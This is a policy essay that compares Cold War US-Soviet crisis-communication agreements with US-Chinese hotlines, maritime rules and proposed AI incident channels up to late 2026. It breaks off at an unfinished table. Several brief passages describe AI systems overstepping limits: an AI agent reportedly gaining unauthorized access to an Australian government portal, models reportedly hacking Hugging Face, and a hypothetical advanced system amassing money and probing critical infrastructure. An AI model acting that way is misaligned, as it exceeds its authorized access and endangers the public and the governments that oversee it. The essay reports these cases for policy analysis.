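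The tax dispute may have been an excuse. A chronology in the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) lists the center among American and Russian efforts to cooperate on missile defence, over which the two governments soon fell out. If Russian officials had come to see the center as part of a policy they disliked, they would have had little reason to compromise over customs duties. However, neither Jamison's account nor the cable gives this reason.

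The simpler explanation is that a shared building raises questions that a message link avoids, such as who pays if a worker is injured and whose courts hear the case. The existing risk reduction centers rarely raised such questions, because each government ran its own. Both countries could also already send launch notices through those centers, so delaying the shared center did less harm than it would have without them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* called the proposed center potentially pathbreaking, but even a very useful project can stall if no senior official thinks the remaining details are worth the effort to settle.

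### Locks for nuclear weapons

American help with nuclear safety is a useful test because the United States gave it to some countries and refused it to others. A permissive action link is an electromechanical lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without entering a code. An environmental sensing device distinguishes a weapon's normal flight from something like a fall off a loading truck, so an accident does not set the weapon off.

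Every country has some interest in its rivals having these devices. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the locks should go to any country that acquired nuclear weapons, including Iran. The United States shared safety and security technology with Britain, France and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, but withheld important techniques from China and Pakistan.

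In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) used archives and interviews with senior participants to study four of these decisions. Existing explanations focused on why a government might not want to help. Helping with safety could look like approval of nuclear weapons and encourage other states to build them. A country with safer weapons might also take more risks with them (risk compensation). And a government that helps an unpopular country with its nuclear weapons can expect political trouble at home and abroad.

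Ding argued that these explanations overlook how one rival helps the other. A basic device is easy to share because the recipient mainly needs the idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that the Americans were putting coded locks on their weapons, they could design locks to suit Soviet ones.

More complex devices depend on tacit knowledge, know-how that experts have trouble writing down and usually pass on by working together. If a lock is part of a warhead's internal wiring, an engineer can hardly explain how to fit it without discussing how the warhead works. The recipient's questions may also reveal the design or weaknesses of its own weapons. Ding found that scientists need to cooperate closely on technical work to build enough trust to pass on tacit knowledge without giving away secrets.

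The table sets his four cases beside the two older explanations. The ratings for political cost and proliferation risk are rough judgments, not Ding's.

| Recipient | Technology | Political cost | Proliferation risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | High | Low | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | High | Low | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | High | High | Withheld |
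| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Low | Low | Shared |

Proliferation does not explain the Chinese case well, because China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and American help in the 1990s could not have turned it into a nuclear power. Political risk explains it better, since the decade began soon after the killings around Tiananmen Square and ended with American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. But political risk does not easily explain the Soviet case, because the United States shared information with its main enemy in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis.

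Ding's explanation fits all four cases. The Soviet Union received basic technology without much cooperation between American and Soviet weapons scientists. Russia received complex technology when American and Russian scientists were working closely together. China and Pakistan asked for more than their scientists' relations with the Americans could support.

Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. American officials could describe the idea of a lock discreetly, so telling the Soviets may have been politically easier than the general hostility suggests. Relations with Russia in the 1990s were friendly enough to explain both the sharing and the close scientific contacts. A clearer test would be a case in which a government refused to share a basic device for political reasons, or shared a complex one even though the two countries' scientists had hardly met.

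It is also hard to predict how much technical cooperation will build enough trust. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after relations opened in the early 1970s. He describes the Chinese as latecomers who were eager to learn. By Ding's account, these contacts did not build the trust needed to discuss the most complex safety devices on weapons. Ding's theory is plausible, but it would be easier to test with a measure of trust that does not depend on whether the sharing succeeded.

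The rivalry that makes these contacts valuable can also disrupt them. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security, although experts from the two countries still meet.

Ding's finding also helps explain the source of the gap in Grieco's formula. A basic lock gives both sides roughly the same gain in safety, but a complex one may also teach the recipient something about warheads. It would then resemble the third deal in the table of invented numbers, which failed once k exceeded about 1.7. If experienced scientists could reduce the value of what leaks from 0.3 to 0.05, the same deal would remain acceptable until k reached 10. Technical cooperation can therefore make a deal acceptable even if neither government becomes less suspicious of the other.

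### Shared danger and unequal gains

A deal with equal gains is worth the same to a state however much it cares about relative gains (k), so signing one is almost no evidence of how large k is. The four agreements show that concern about relative gains did not stop the superpowers from cooperating where their gains were nearly equal, but not that a shared danger overcame that concern where the gains were unequal.

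A few deals come closer to showing this. The Soviet navy accepted INCSEA without the fixed distances it wanted, on terms that suited American intelligence better. But the disadvantage was small, because the navy still gained protection for its ships and kept the right to reopen the question.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Lacy noted that Soviet leaders had accepted unequal reductions over objections at home. But Gorbachev also wanted to save money and improve relations with the West, so the treaty is weak evidence of how much the fear of accidents mattered. A country that gives up more missiles may also gain at least as much as its rival, as the submarine example shows.

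American help with locks for Soviet nuclear weapons in the early 1960s may be the best candidate, since the information went to a bitter enemy. But the United States mainly wanted Soviet weapons to be safer, and the locks did not make them more powerful. Russia was the only country among Ding's cases to receive the complex technology, which carried a greater risk of revealing secrets, and it did so after the Cold War had ended.

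## Applying the method to the United States and China

From the late 1990s, American officials tried to achieve with China what the agreements with Moscow had achieved. The two governments now have several communication links and sets of rules for avoiding clashes, but Chinese officials have declined to use the links in most crises.

### What Washington copied

In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland 2026) traces the first US-Chinese hotline, a secure telephone link between the presidents, to talks that began after this confrontation. In January 1998 the two governments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which set up annual talks on safety at sea, and in April they announced the hotline.

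| US-Chinese arrangement | Nearest Soviet model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents' telephone link, 1998 | 1963 hotline | Carries voice instead of text |
| MMCA, 1998 | INCSEA | A pact between defence ministries, mainly for consultation |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | None | Connects senior defence officials, by voice and since 2015 also by video |
| Two memoranda, 2014 | INCSEA's rules and the notices sent through the risk reduction centers | Not binding |
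| Cybercrime hotline, 2016 | Cyber notices sent through the risk reduction centers since 2013 | A separate link |

The designers of the 1963 hotline rejected voice as too risky in a crisis. Voice had a further drawback with China, because a telephone call conveys nothing if the other side does not pick up. By contrast, Brezhnev could ignore Carter's message on Poland in 1980, but he still received it.

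The MMCA copied INCSEA's confidential annual meetings, with the two countries taking turns as host. According to a 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded too much like the Cold War. They also left out of the agreement the signals that let American and Soviet captains tell each other what they were about to do. Western Pacific navies filled this gap in 2000 with a regional code of signals, and 21 of them, including China's, reconfirmed their commitment to it in 2014.

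In November 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for encounters between ships, including INCSEA's ban on simulating attacks by aiming weapons. Rules for aircraft followed ten months later. The other 2014 memorandum provided for notices of major military activities, which the two sides planned to send over the defence telephone link.

American officials proposed the defence link in the early 2000s, but China did not agree until February 2008, three months after refusing to let American warships shelter from a storm in Hong Kong. Freeman and McFarland see the timing as part of a pattern in which China suspends military contacts during a crisis and negotiates new ones afterwards to repair relations.

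### Calls that China did not answer

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States called it an accident, and President Bill Clinton tried to telephone Chinese leader Jiang Zemin. Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts. Like Johnson after the attack on the *Liberty*, Clinton wanted to explain an event that the other side might misread. But Johnson was explaining aircraft that were still on their way, whereas Jiang lost little by waiting because the bombs had already fallen. Refusing the call also showed the Chinese public that he was angry.

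On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airstrip. China held the crew for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, called the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which took 12 hours to answer. He was using an ordinary diplomatic channel, so the delay is better evidence of how Chinese officials handle a crisis than of how well the presidents' hotline works.

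The defence telephone link had a clearer test in February 2023. After the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed its territory, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the link. American officials had understood that the link existed for this kind of event, but Wei refused the call. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

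China then turned down a meeting between the defence ministers that June (Yamaguchi, 2023, *US defense secretary calls China’s refusal to meet unfortunate*). Contact between the ministers resumed only in April 2024, about 14 months after the refused call (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*).

China was similarly unresponsive in between. In 2016 the crew of a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return and then ignored them. In August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, neither Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, could reach his Chinese counterpart.

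Freeman and McFarland suggest that experience with Moscow led American officials to expect a quick reply to any hotline message. The Soviet record only partly justified this expectation, since American and Soviet leaders had sometimes left the hotline unused at dangerous moments. Still, Kosygin started most of the exchanges in 1967, while a Chinese leader did not call first in any of the known US-Chinese cases.

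### Seat belts for a speeding driver

Freeman and McFarland, drawing on experts' assessments of Chinese leaders' thinking, describe a serious objection to these arrangements. American ships and planes regularly gather intelligence near China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. In this view, rules that make the encounters safer would encourage the United States to continue them, just as a seat belt might make a speeding driver feel safe enough to keep speeding.

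The objection has two parts. The first is that risk compensation can leave China worse off even when the rules prevent accidents. In an invented example, the United States flies 100 surveillance missions a year off China, each with a 1 percent chance of a collision. Agreed rules halve that chance, but the United States responds by flying 150 missions. The expected number of collisions falls from 1 a year to 0.75, and the United States gets more intelligence. China avoids a quarter of a collision a year but has to put up with 50 more flights. If it would rather have one more collision than 200 more flights, it is better off without the rules.

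The other part concerns legitimacy and would hold even if the number of flights stayed the same. A government that negotiates how close a spy plane may come has partly accepted that the plane may fly there. The Soviet Union could accept this in 1972 because its own ships were watching the American navy, so both sides were making the same concession.

There is little evidence for the first part. American reconnaissance flights off China were routine by 2001, long before the 2014 rules, and refusing a stricter agreement has not ended them. The legitimacy argument is harder to dismiss because it is about what China would concede and does not depend on how American pilots respond.

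Beijing also says it would rather prevent crises than manage them. It considers the "root cause" of instability political, because in its view Washington does not accept the legitimacy of China's political system or respect what China calls its core interests. American interest in hotlines therefore looks to Beijing like a distraction from the real dispute. This preference is convenient for Beijing because it puts most of the burden of change on Washington, but it is not absurd. The Black Sea collisions ended after Washington and Moscow settled their legal dispute, which INCSEA had not addressed.

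Chinese strategists have also described crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining leverage. A leader who thinks this way may not want to calm his opponent too early.

A more mundane explanation is that Chinese officials need permission to talk. Top leaders make decisions after consulting across the party and the government, which can take days. A junior officer who answers an American call on his own initiative risks an accusation of foreign influence. The risk analyst Christian Ruhl has proposed a text link on which an official could acknowledge a message without replying, so that Washington would know it had arrived while the leadership decided what to say.

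Such a link would help if officials stay silent because they need approval to talk. That could well explain the 12-hour silence in 2001. It does not explain 2023, when the ministry gave a political reason for refusing, and it only partly explains 1999, when China's top leader himself declined to talk.

### The argument over a US-Chinese INCSEA

Several American officers and scholars wanted to go beyond consultation and negotiate an agreement like INCSEA with China. Admiral Timothy Keating raised the idea in 2007, at his confirmation hearing to command American forces in the Pacific. Retired Rear Admiral Eric McVadon took it up after a dangerous encounter in March 2009. Two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of the American ship, forcing it to make an emergency halt.

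Pedrozo, who had worked on the MMCA negotiations at the Pentagon, argued in 2012 that this would be a mistake. His strongest argument was about the law of the sea. A coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its shore. The United States holds that foreign militaries may still operate there freely, including to gather intelligence, but China claims the right to restrict them. Pedrozo expected Chinese negotiators to demand minimum distances, as the Soviets had, and then use them to push American surveillance out of the zone.

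The Soviet Union and the United States also disagreed about the law, but mainly about a narrow strip of territorial waters. INCSEA covered the open ocean, where most of their encounters took place. Most of the incidents off China happen inside the disputed zone. The Naval Institute article, which favours a new agreement, concedes that delegations will "talk past each other" until they agree on what counts as international waters.

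Pedrozo's second strong point was that the Chinese navy was no longer doing most of the harassing. Between 2005 and 2009, the harassment came mainly from maritime and fisheries agencies outside the defence ministry, and in 2009 from cargo ships and trawlers acting for the government. An agreement between navies would not have bound these agencies or ships.

The Naval Institute article proposes an agreement between the two governments instead of their defence ministries. INCSEA was also an agreement between governments. The Chinese leadership has repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off contacts the ministry had agreed to. A government-level agreement could at least cover the maritime agencies, but it is less clear that it would survive a crisis, since the presidents' hotline was agreed at the highest level and Jiang still refused Clinton's call.

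His other objections have aged less well or were weaker to begin with:

- **Prestige:** Pedrozo thought an agreement would treat China's navy as an equal, which it was not, and help it win a larger budget. At the time the United States had 11 aircraft carriers and China had none. China has since put carriers into service without an INCSEA. Prestige also seems to have been one of the reasons the Soviet navy complied.
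- **Cold War associations:** He worried that such an agreement would define the relationship as hostile. The MMCA's drafters had already dealt with this by choosing another name.
- **Bad faith:** He listed promises that China had broken to its neighbours and expected it to break this one. But the Soviet navy had a long record of harassment before 1972, and that record was the reason for INCSEA.
- **Existing rules:** He agreed with Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, that ordinary collision rules and the regional signal code were enough if China obeyed them.

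The 2014 rules of behaviour gave the two militaries much of what Keating and McVadon had wanted, so they were a partial test of that proposal. Confrontations continued, which fits Pedrozo's view that the problem was compliance rather than a shortage of rules. The evidence is weak, because there is no consistent public count of encounters before and after 2014.

The Naval Institute article adds two reasons why similar rules have worked less well with China. The first is that incidents are now more public. INCSEA complaints stayed private, and American officers even had a stamp restricting the review papers to American and Soviet eyes. At one review, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished. American and Chinese commanders are now more likely to learn of an incident from social media, and it is harder for an admiral to admit fault after his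 pilot has been accused in public. The second is that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive, or so Admiral Samuel Paparo believed when he was the nominee to lead American forces in the Indo-Pacific. If he was right, the encounters resemble the Soviet ramming of 1988 more than the recklessness that INCSEA was good at restraining.

### The meetings that continued

Lower-level talks have done better than calls between leaders. The two militaries held a special MMCA meeting in Guam in September 2001, five months after the EP-3 collision, and another meeting in Beijing that December. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet Austin (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*), but the MMCA's annual conference went ahead that month.

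In an older precedent, the United States and China began regular talks in the 1950s without recognizing each other, at a time when Eisenhower was repeatedly threatening China with nuclear weapons. The talks continued until Henry Kissinger visited China in 1971. The meetings may have been little more than structured shouting matches, but Freeman and McFarland report that the talks are credited with lowering the risk of war at several points.

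Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But Chinese leaders have suspended routine military contacts, and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them only at a summit with President Biden in November 2023. The Americans have also used meetings to show displeasure, as in 1985, when they delayed the annual INCSEA review by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

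Attendance also does not show that the talks make anyone safer. Pedrozo complained that Chinese delegates used MMCA meetings to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan and American surveillance, and avoided serious discussion of the disputed zone. The meetings still give officers who handle incidents a chance to get to know their counterparts, and restarting them is easier than setting up new ones from scratch.

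### Commitments since September 2026

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. The US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Chinese statement gave few details. The leaders also agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents.

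A U.S.-China working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that the chief delegates, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy and a Chinese senior colonel, discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but there have apparently been gaps, because the two sides set up a crisis communications working group in 2020 and Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) counted this meeting as the fourth.

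By mid-November, work on the memorandum was going slowly. According to the Russian magazine *Profil*, the *South China Morning Post*'s sources blamed divisions inside the American administration. If so, Beijing was not the only obstacle this time.

The MMCA's annual meeting took place in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, after a working group met in Hawaii in May. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that officers reviewed how the two sides had carried out the rules of behaviour and agreed on topics for 2027. On November 19, at the three-way summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention. He and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations.

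These commitments came when the two presidents were on good terms, so they are weak evidence about whether China would answer a call in another crisis like the 2023 balloon incident. They are good evidence that both governments want to talk in calm periods, but that was already fairly clear.

### When both sides see a danger

The best-known success of the defence telephone link came in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that Trump might start a military clash before the American election. Retired officers and scholars passed this worry on to the Pentagon through unofficial meetings with their American counterparts. Milley called his Chinese counterpart and assured him that no attack was coming, and the Chinese side seemed glad to hear it.

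This call worked even though relations were poor in 2020, when China expelled American journalists and the United States closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. It probably worked because Chinese commanders thought an attack might be imminent, whereas in 2023 nobody in Beijing expected a war over a balloon. A government that fears an attack has an obvious reason to listen to reassurance, but one that is merely angry can refuse it in protest and lose little. Privacy may also have mattered, since Milley's call was secret at the time and the balloon had been on television for days.

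Freeman and McFarland cite two Chinese scholars who think the United States and China lack the balance that existed in the Cold War. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that a weaker China cannot be as open as the United States in building crisis mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Information about China's forces could help a stronger opponent find and destroy them.

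The United States and China are also in unequal positions at sea. The American and Soviet navies each faced harassment from the other, but the encounters that worry American and Chinese officials mostly happen near China. American officials see a danger to both sides that common rules could reduce, while Chinese officials see the American presence as an intrusion that the risk of an accident might discourage.

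The Soviet agreements therefore depended on the two governments' attitudes as well as on good equipment and careful wording. Both thought that a collision or a misreading could hurt them badly, and both expected such incidents to happen to them. This could become more true of China as its navy sails further from home and its own ships need protection. Pedrozo thought that Beijing might change its view of the law as its navy grew stronger, just as the Soviet Union changed its view of innocent passage in 1989.

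## AI incident proposals and the US-Chinese channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. American analysts had been proposing something like it for at least five years. Most started from one of the Cold War agreements and asked how to adapt it to machines that act on their own.

### Uncrewed vehicles and the 1972 rules

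INCSEA was written for ships and aircraft with people on board. Its first article defines an aircraft as a "manned" military craft, and a warship as a ship with an officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. A drone falls outside the first definition, and a robot boat probably falls outside the second. The agreement's signals are also meant for people to read, and when officers discuss a complaint at the annual review, they ask what the captain was doing.

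People also treat a vehicle differently when no one is aboard. Chinese sailors seized an American underwater drone in 2016, but seizing a vessel with Americans aboard would have been a far graver step. In their 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned that leaders might accept more risk if they thought fewer lives were at stake. By then, drones had been involved in escalating incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

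Horowitz and Scharre worried more about vehicles that choose their own actions. A human captain in disputed waters can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous boat follows its programming, and its programmers cannot foresee every crisis. A commander who sends one into a tense situation has therefore fixed some of his responses in advance, including some he may no longer want. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre thought no AI system could understand such broad guidance. Newer systems handle general instructions much better, but a commander may still be unable to predict what they will do.

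Their remedy was an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on INCSEA. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it, also suggested one. The agreement is meant for encounters such as an uncrewed patrol boat suddenly turning towards a rival's destroyer. The destroyer's captain cannot tell whether the boat is malfunctioning, following a programmed rule or carrying out an order to attack. If the two navies had agreed how such boats behave near warships, the captain would know better what to expect, and his navy would have somewhere to complain afterwards.

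The dispute over fixed distances between ships might be settled differently for autonomous boats. In 1972 the Americans preferred words such as "caution", which an experienced captain can interpret, but a programmer would rather have a number. A rival who knows that number, however, can steer right up to the limit, confident that the boat will not react.

### A hotline for AI accidents

Rules for drones don't cover an AI system that causes trouble from inside a data centre. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a link that would cover both civilian and military systems. The two governments could create a new channel or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines.

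He gave two examples of when they might use it. In one, an American autonomous vehicle in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the vehicle's behavior is unintended. Johnson sent a similar message about his aircraft after the attack on the *Liberty*.

The other example has no close parallel in how leaders used the Cold War hotline. In it, a leading AI company in a third country has trained a very advanced system, and China learns that the system has begun accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Neither superpower caused the problem, and they may have only minutes to work out a joint response. The nearest Cold War precedent is the plan by Senators Nunn and Warner to have the risk reduction centers help with nuclear terrorism,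 which was left out of the 1987 agreement.

Ruhl also wanted an AI version of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. The original required notice of some missile launches, and the new one could require notice of newly deployed military systems that use AI and of major training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. He pointed out that a 2023 executive order already required American companies to notify their own government of such runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, though a 2026 order has again strengthened federal oversight of the most advanced models. A training run is harder to see from abroad than a missile launch, so a rival would have more trouble detecting one that went unreported.

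The idea had some Chinese support. Ruhl cited Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, who had pointed to INCSEA as a model for managing the risks of US-Chinese competition. Ruhl knew Beijing had ignored hotlines before, but saw this as a reason to work harder at building the habit of using them.

### Two designs from 2026

Two later plans go into more detail. Both come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

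After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which makes provisional recommendations for a link that would carry technical facts about incidents. They define an incident as a single event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. For example, criminals might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and spread them around the world, or a hijacked AI system might attack critical infrastructure in several countries at once. The definition excludes a gradual decline in a model's performance.

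Participation would be voluntary, and the two sides would not use the channel to assign blame or exchange intelligence. If one of the governments was clearly responsible for an attack, the two sides would deal with it outside the channel.

Two events from the summer of 2026 show how high this threshold is. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither event seems to have needed a large-scale emergency response, so neither would probably have qualified. Chinese officials might still have wanted to know why an American system broke into a foreign government's website. A lower threshold would cover such cases,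 along with many trivial ones.

Elmgren and Koh partly deal with this by proposing three tiers of use, which separate sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. They also want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep staff on both sides in practice, much as the risk reduction centers do.

They think the existing links are too slow and that the people on them lack the technical knowledge to judge what an AI incident means. A call on the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, so the link would be useless in Ruhl's stock market example.

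They therefore prefer civilian hosts, since political quarrels seem especially likely to disrupt military contacts. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. CAISI has agreements with the major American developers to test their models before release. The State Department has relevant experience because it already runs the American risk reduction center. The staffing could follow the same pattern, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

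On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead. The regulator is formally both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh would want it to take part as a state body.

Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has a good system for collecting reports of AI incidents at home. During the Cold War, the military officers who ran a warning system knew when it had failed, even if they preferred not to tell Moscow. With AI, a private company may know first, and its government can't notify the other country until the company reports the incident. Elmgren and Koh would start building the channel anyway, because they expect the domestic systems to take too long.

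They also worried that China would demand concessions in return for taking part. They thought the best protection was for both governments to fear roughly the same things, and they saw signs of this. The Trump administration had become more concerned after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a powerful model. President Xi had warned of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Xi's warning and the plan are good evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously at home, but weaker evidence that they would want to tell Washington about an accident.

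In September 2026, Godek and Elmgren proposed starting with a standing dialogue, which would then work out the emergency procedures. They modelled it on the annual MMCA talks on safety at sea. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence links would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

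Participants in the dialogue would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Industry would have seats, unlike in the Cold War agreements. Governments then owned the missiles and warships, so they had no need to invite the manufacturers.

The two plans are compatible, and Elmgren and Koh suggest placing their channel within or next to any standing dialogue. But if the two countries have to agree in that dialogue on what counts as an AI incident before they set up the channel, a long disagreement would leave them without one.

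### Official talks from Geneva to New York

The first official US-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, after Xi and President Biden agreed to them the previous November. Ruhl warned at the time that the diplomats would need to produce concrete measures quickly to be more than a "talk shop".

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first specific commitment from their discussions of AI, but it was only a statement of principle, with no procedure for checking how either country's nuclear command systems work.

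The next step came at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments described it differently. China's Foreign Ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Trump mentioned "guardrails", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks.

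In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of experts on US-Chinese technology relations, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit almost unfruitful on science and technology.

By July the two sides were planning AI talks for September, which would be the first of the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington was interested because it was afraid of losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month.

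Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20, about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit. He proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were not part of the talks and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

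The meeting was mainly about trade. Xinhua's account, which appeared in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), ended with a single sentence on AI. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, which overlooks their earlier one in Geneva.

The plan still needed Trump's approval, according to *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026). He did not sound keen on it. On September 24, hours before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi then said publicly that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

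### The September texts

The White House announced the agreement late on September 25, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. The table compares the wording of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

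| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

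The passages are so similar that the two delegations almost certainly worked from a common draft. They differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government continued to write "AI".

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The 1963 hotline memorandum was just as brief, but it came with a detailed technical annex. If the AI incident channel has such an annex, neither government has published it. The Chinese list of eight results includes the channel and the dialogue together as the seventh.

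American officials were quick to stress the agreement's limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability last. He was talking about the whole summit, including the planned memorandum on military crises, not only about AI.

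Some AI executives wanted much more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the UN Security Council on September 23 that countries should begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He said they should then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with a two-country version of his last step. The superpowers similarly agreed on the hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited any missiles.

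### Shenzhen and the state of the channel

The agreement left a lot of work to do. A week later, in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) still described the system as something the United States would propose.

On November 10, Bessent gave a speech in New York about his goals for the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover methods of testing advanced models, and that the direct channel was for serious incidents. This is vaguer than his September proposal, which referred to national security threats, and he does not seem to have explained the change.

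Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They sounded far apart on AI in public, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

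This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the 2024 commitment came from the two leaders, while this one rests on an interview with the US treasury secretary. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how it would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean requiring an officer to approve every strike or only to switch the system on.

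It is unclear whether the leaders' meeting counted as the November exchange promised in both texts, or whether officials held a separate one. The table compares the two IAPS designs with what the two governments have made public about the channel.

| | Elmgren and Koh's channel | Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Official channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
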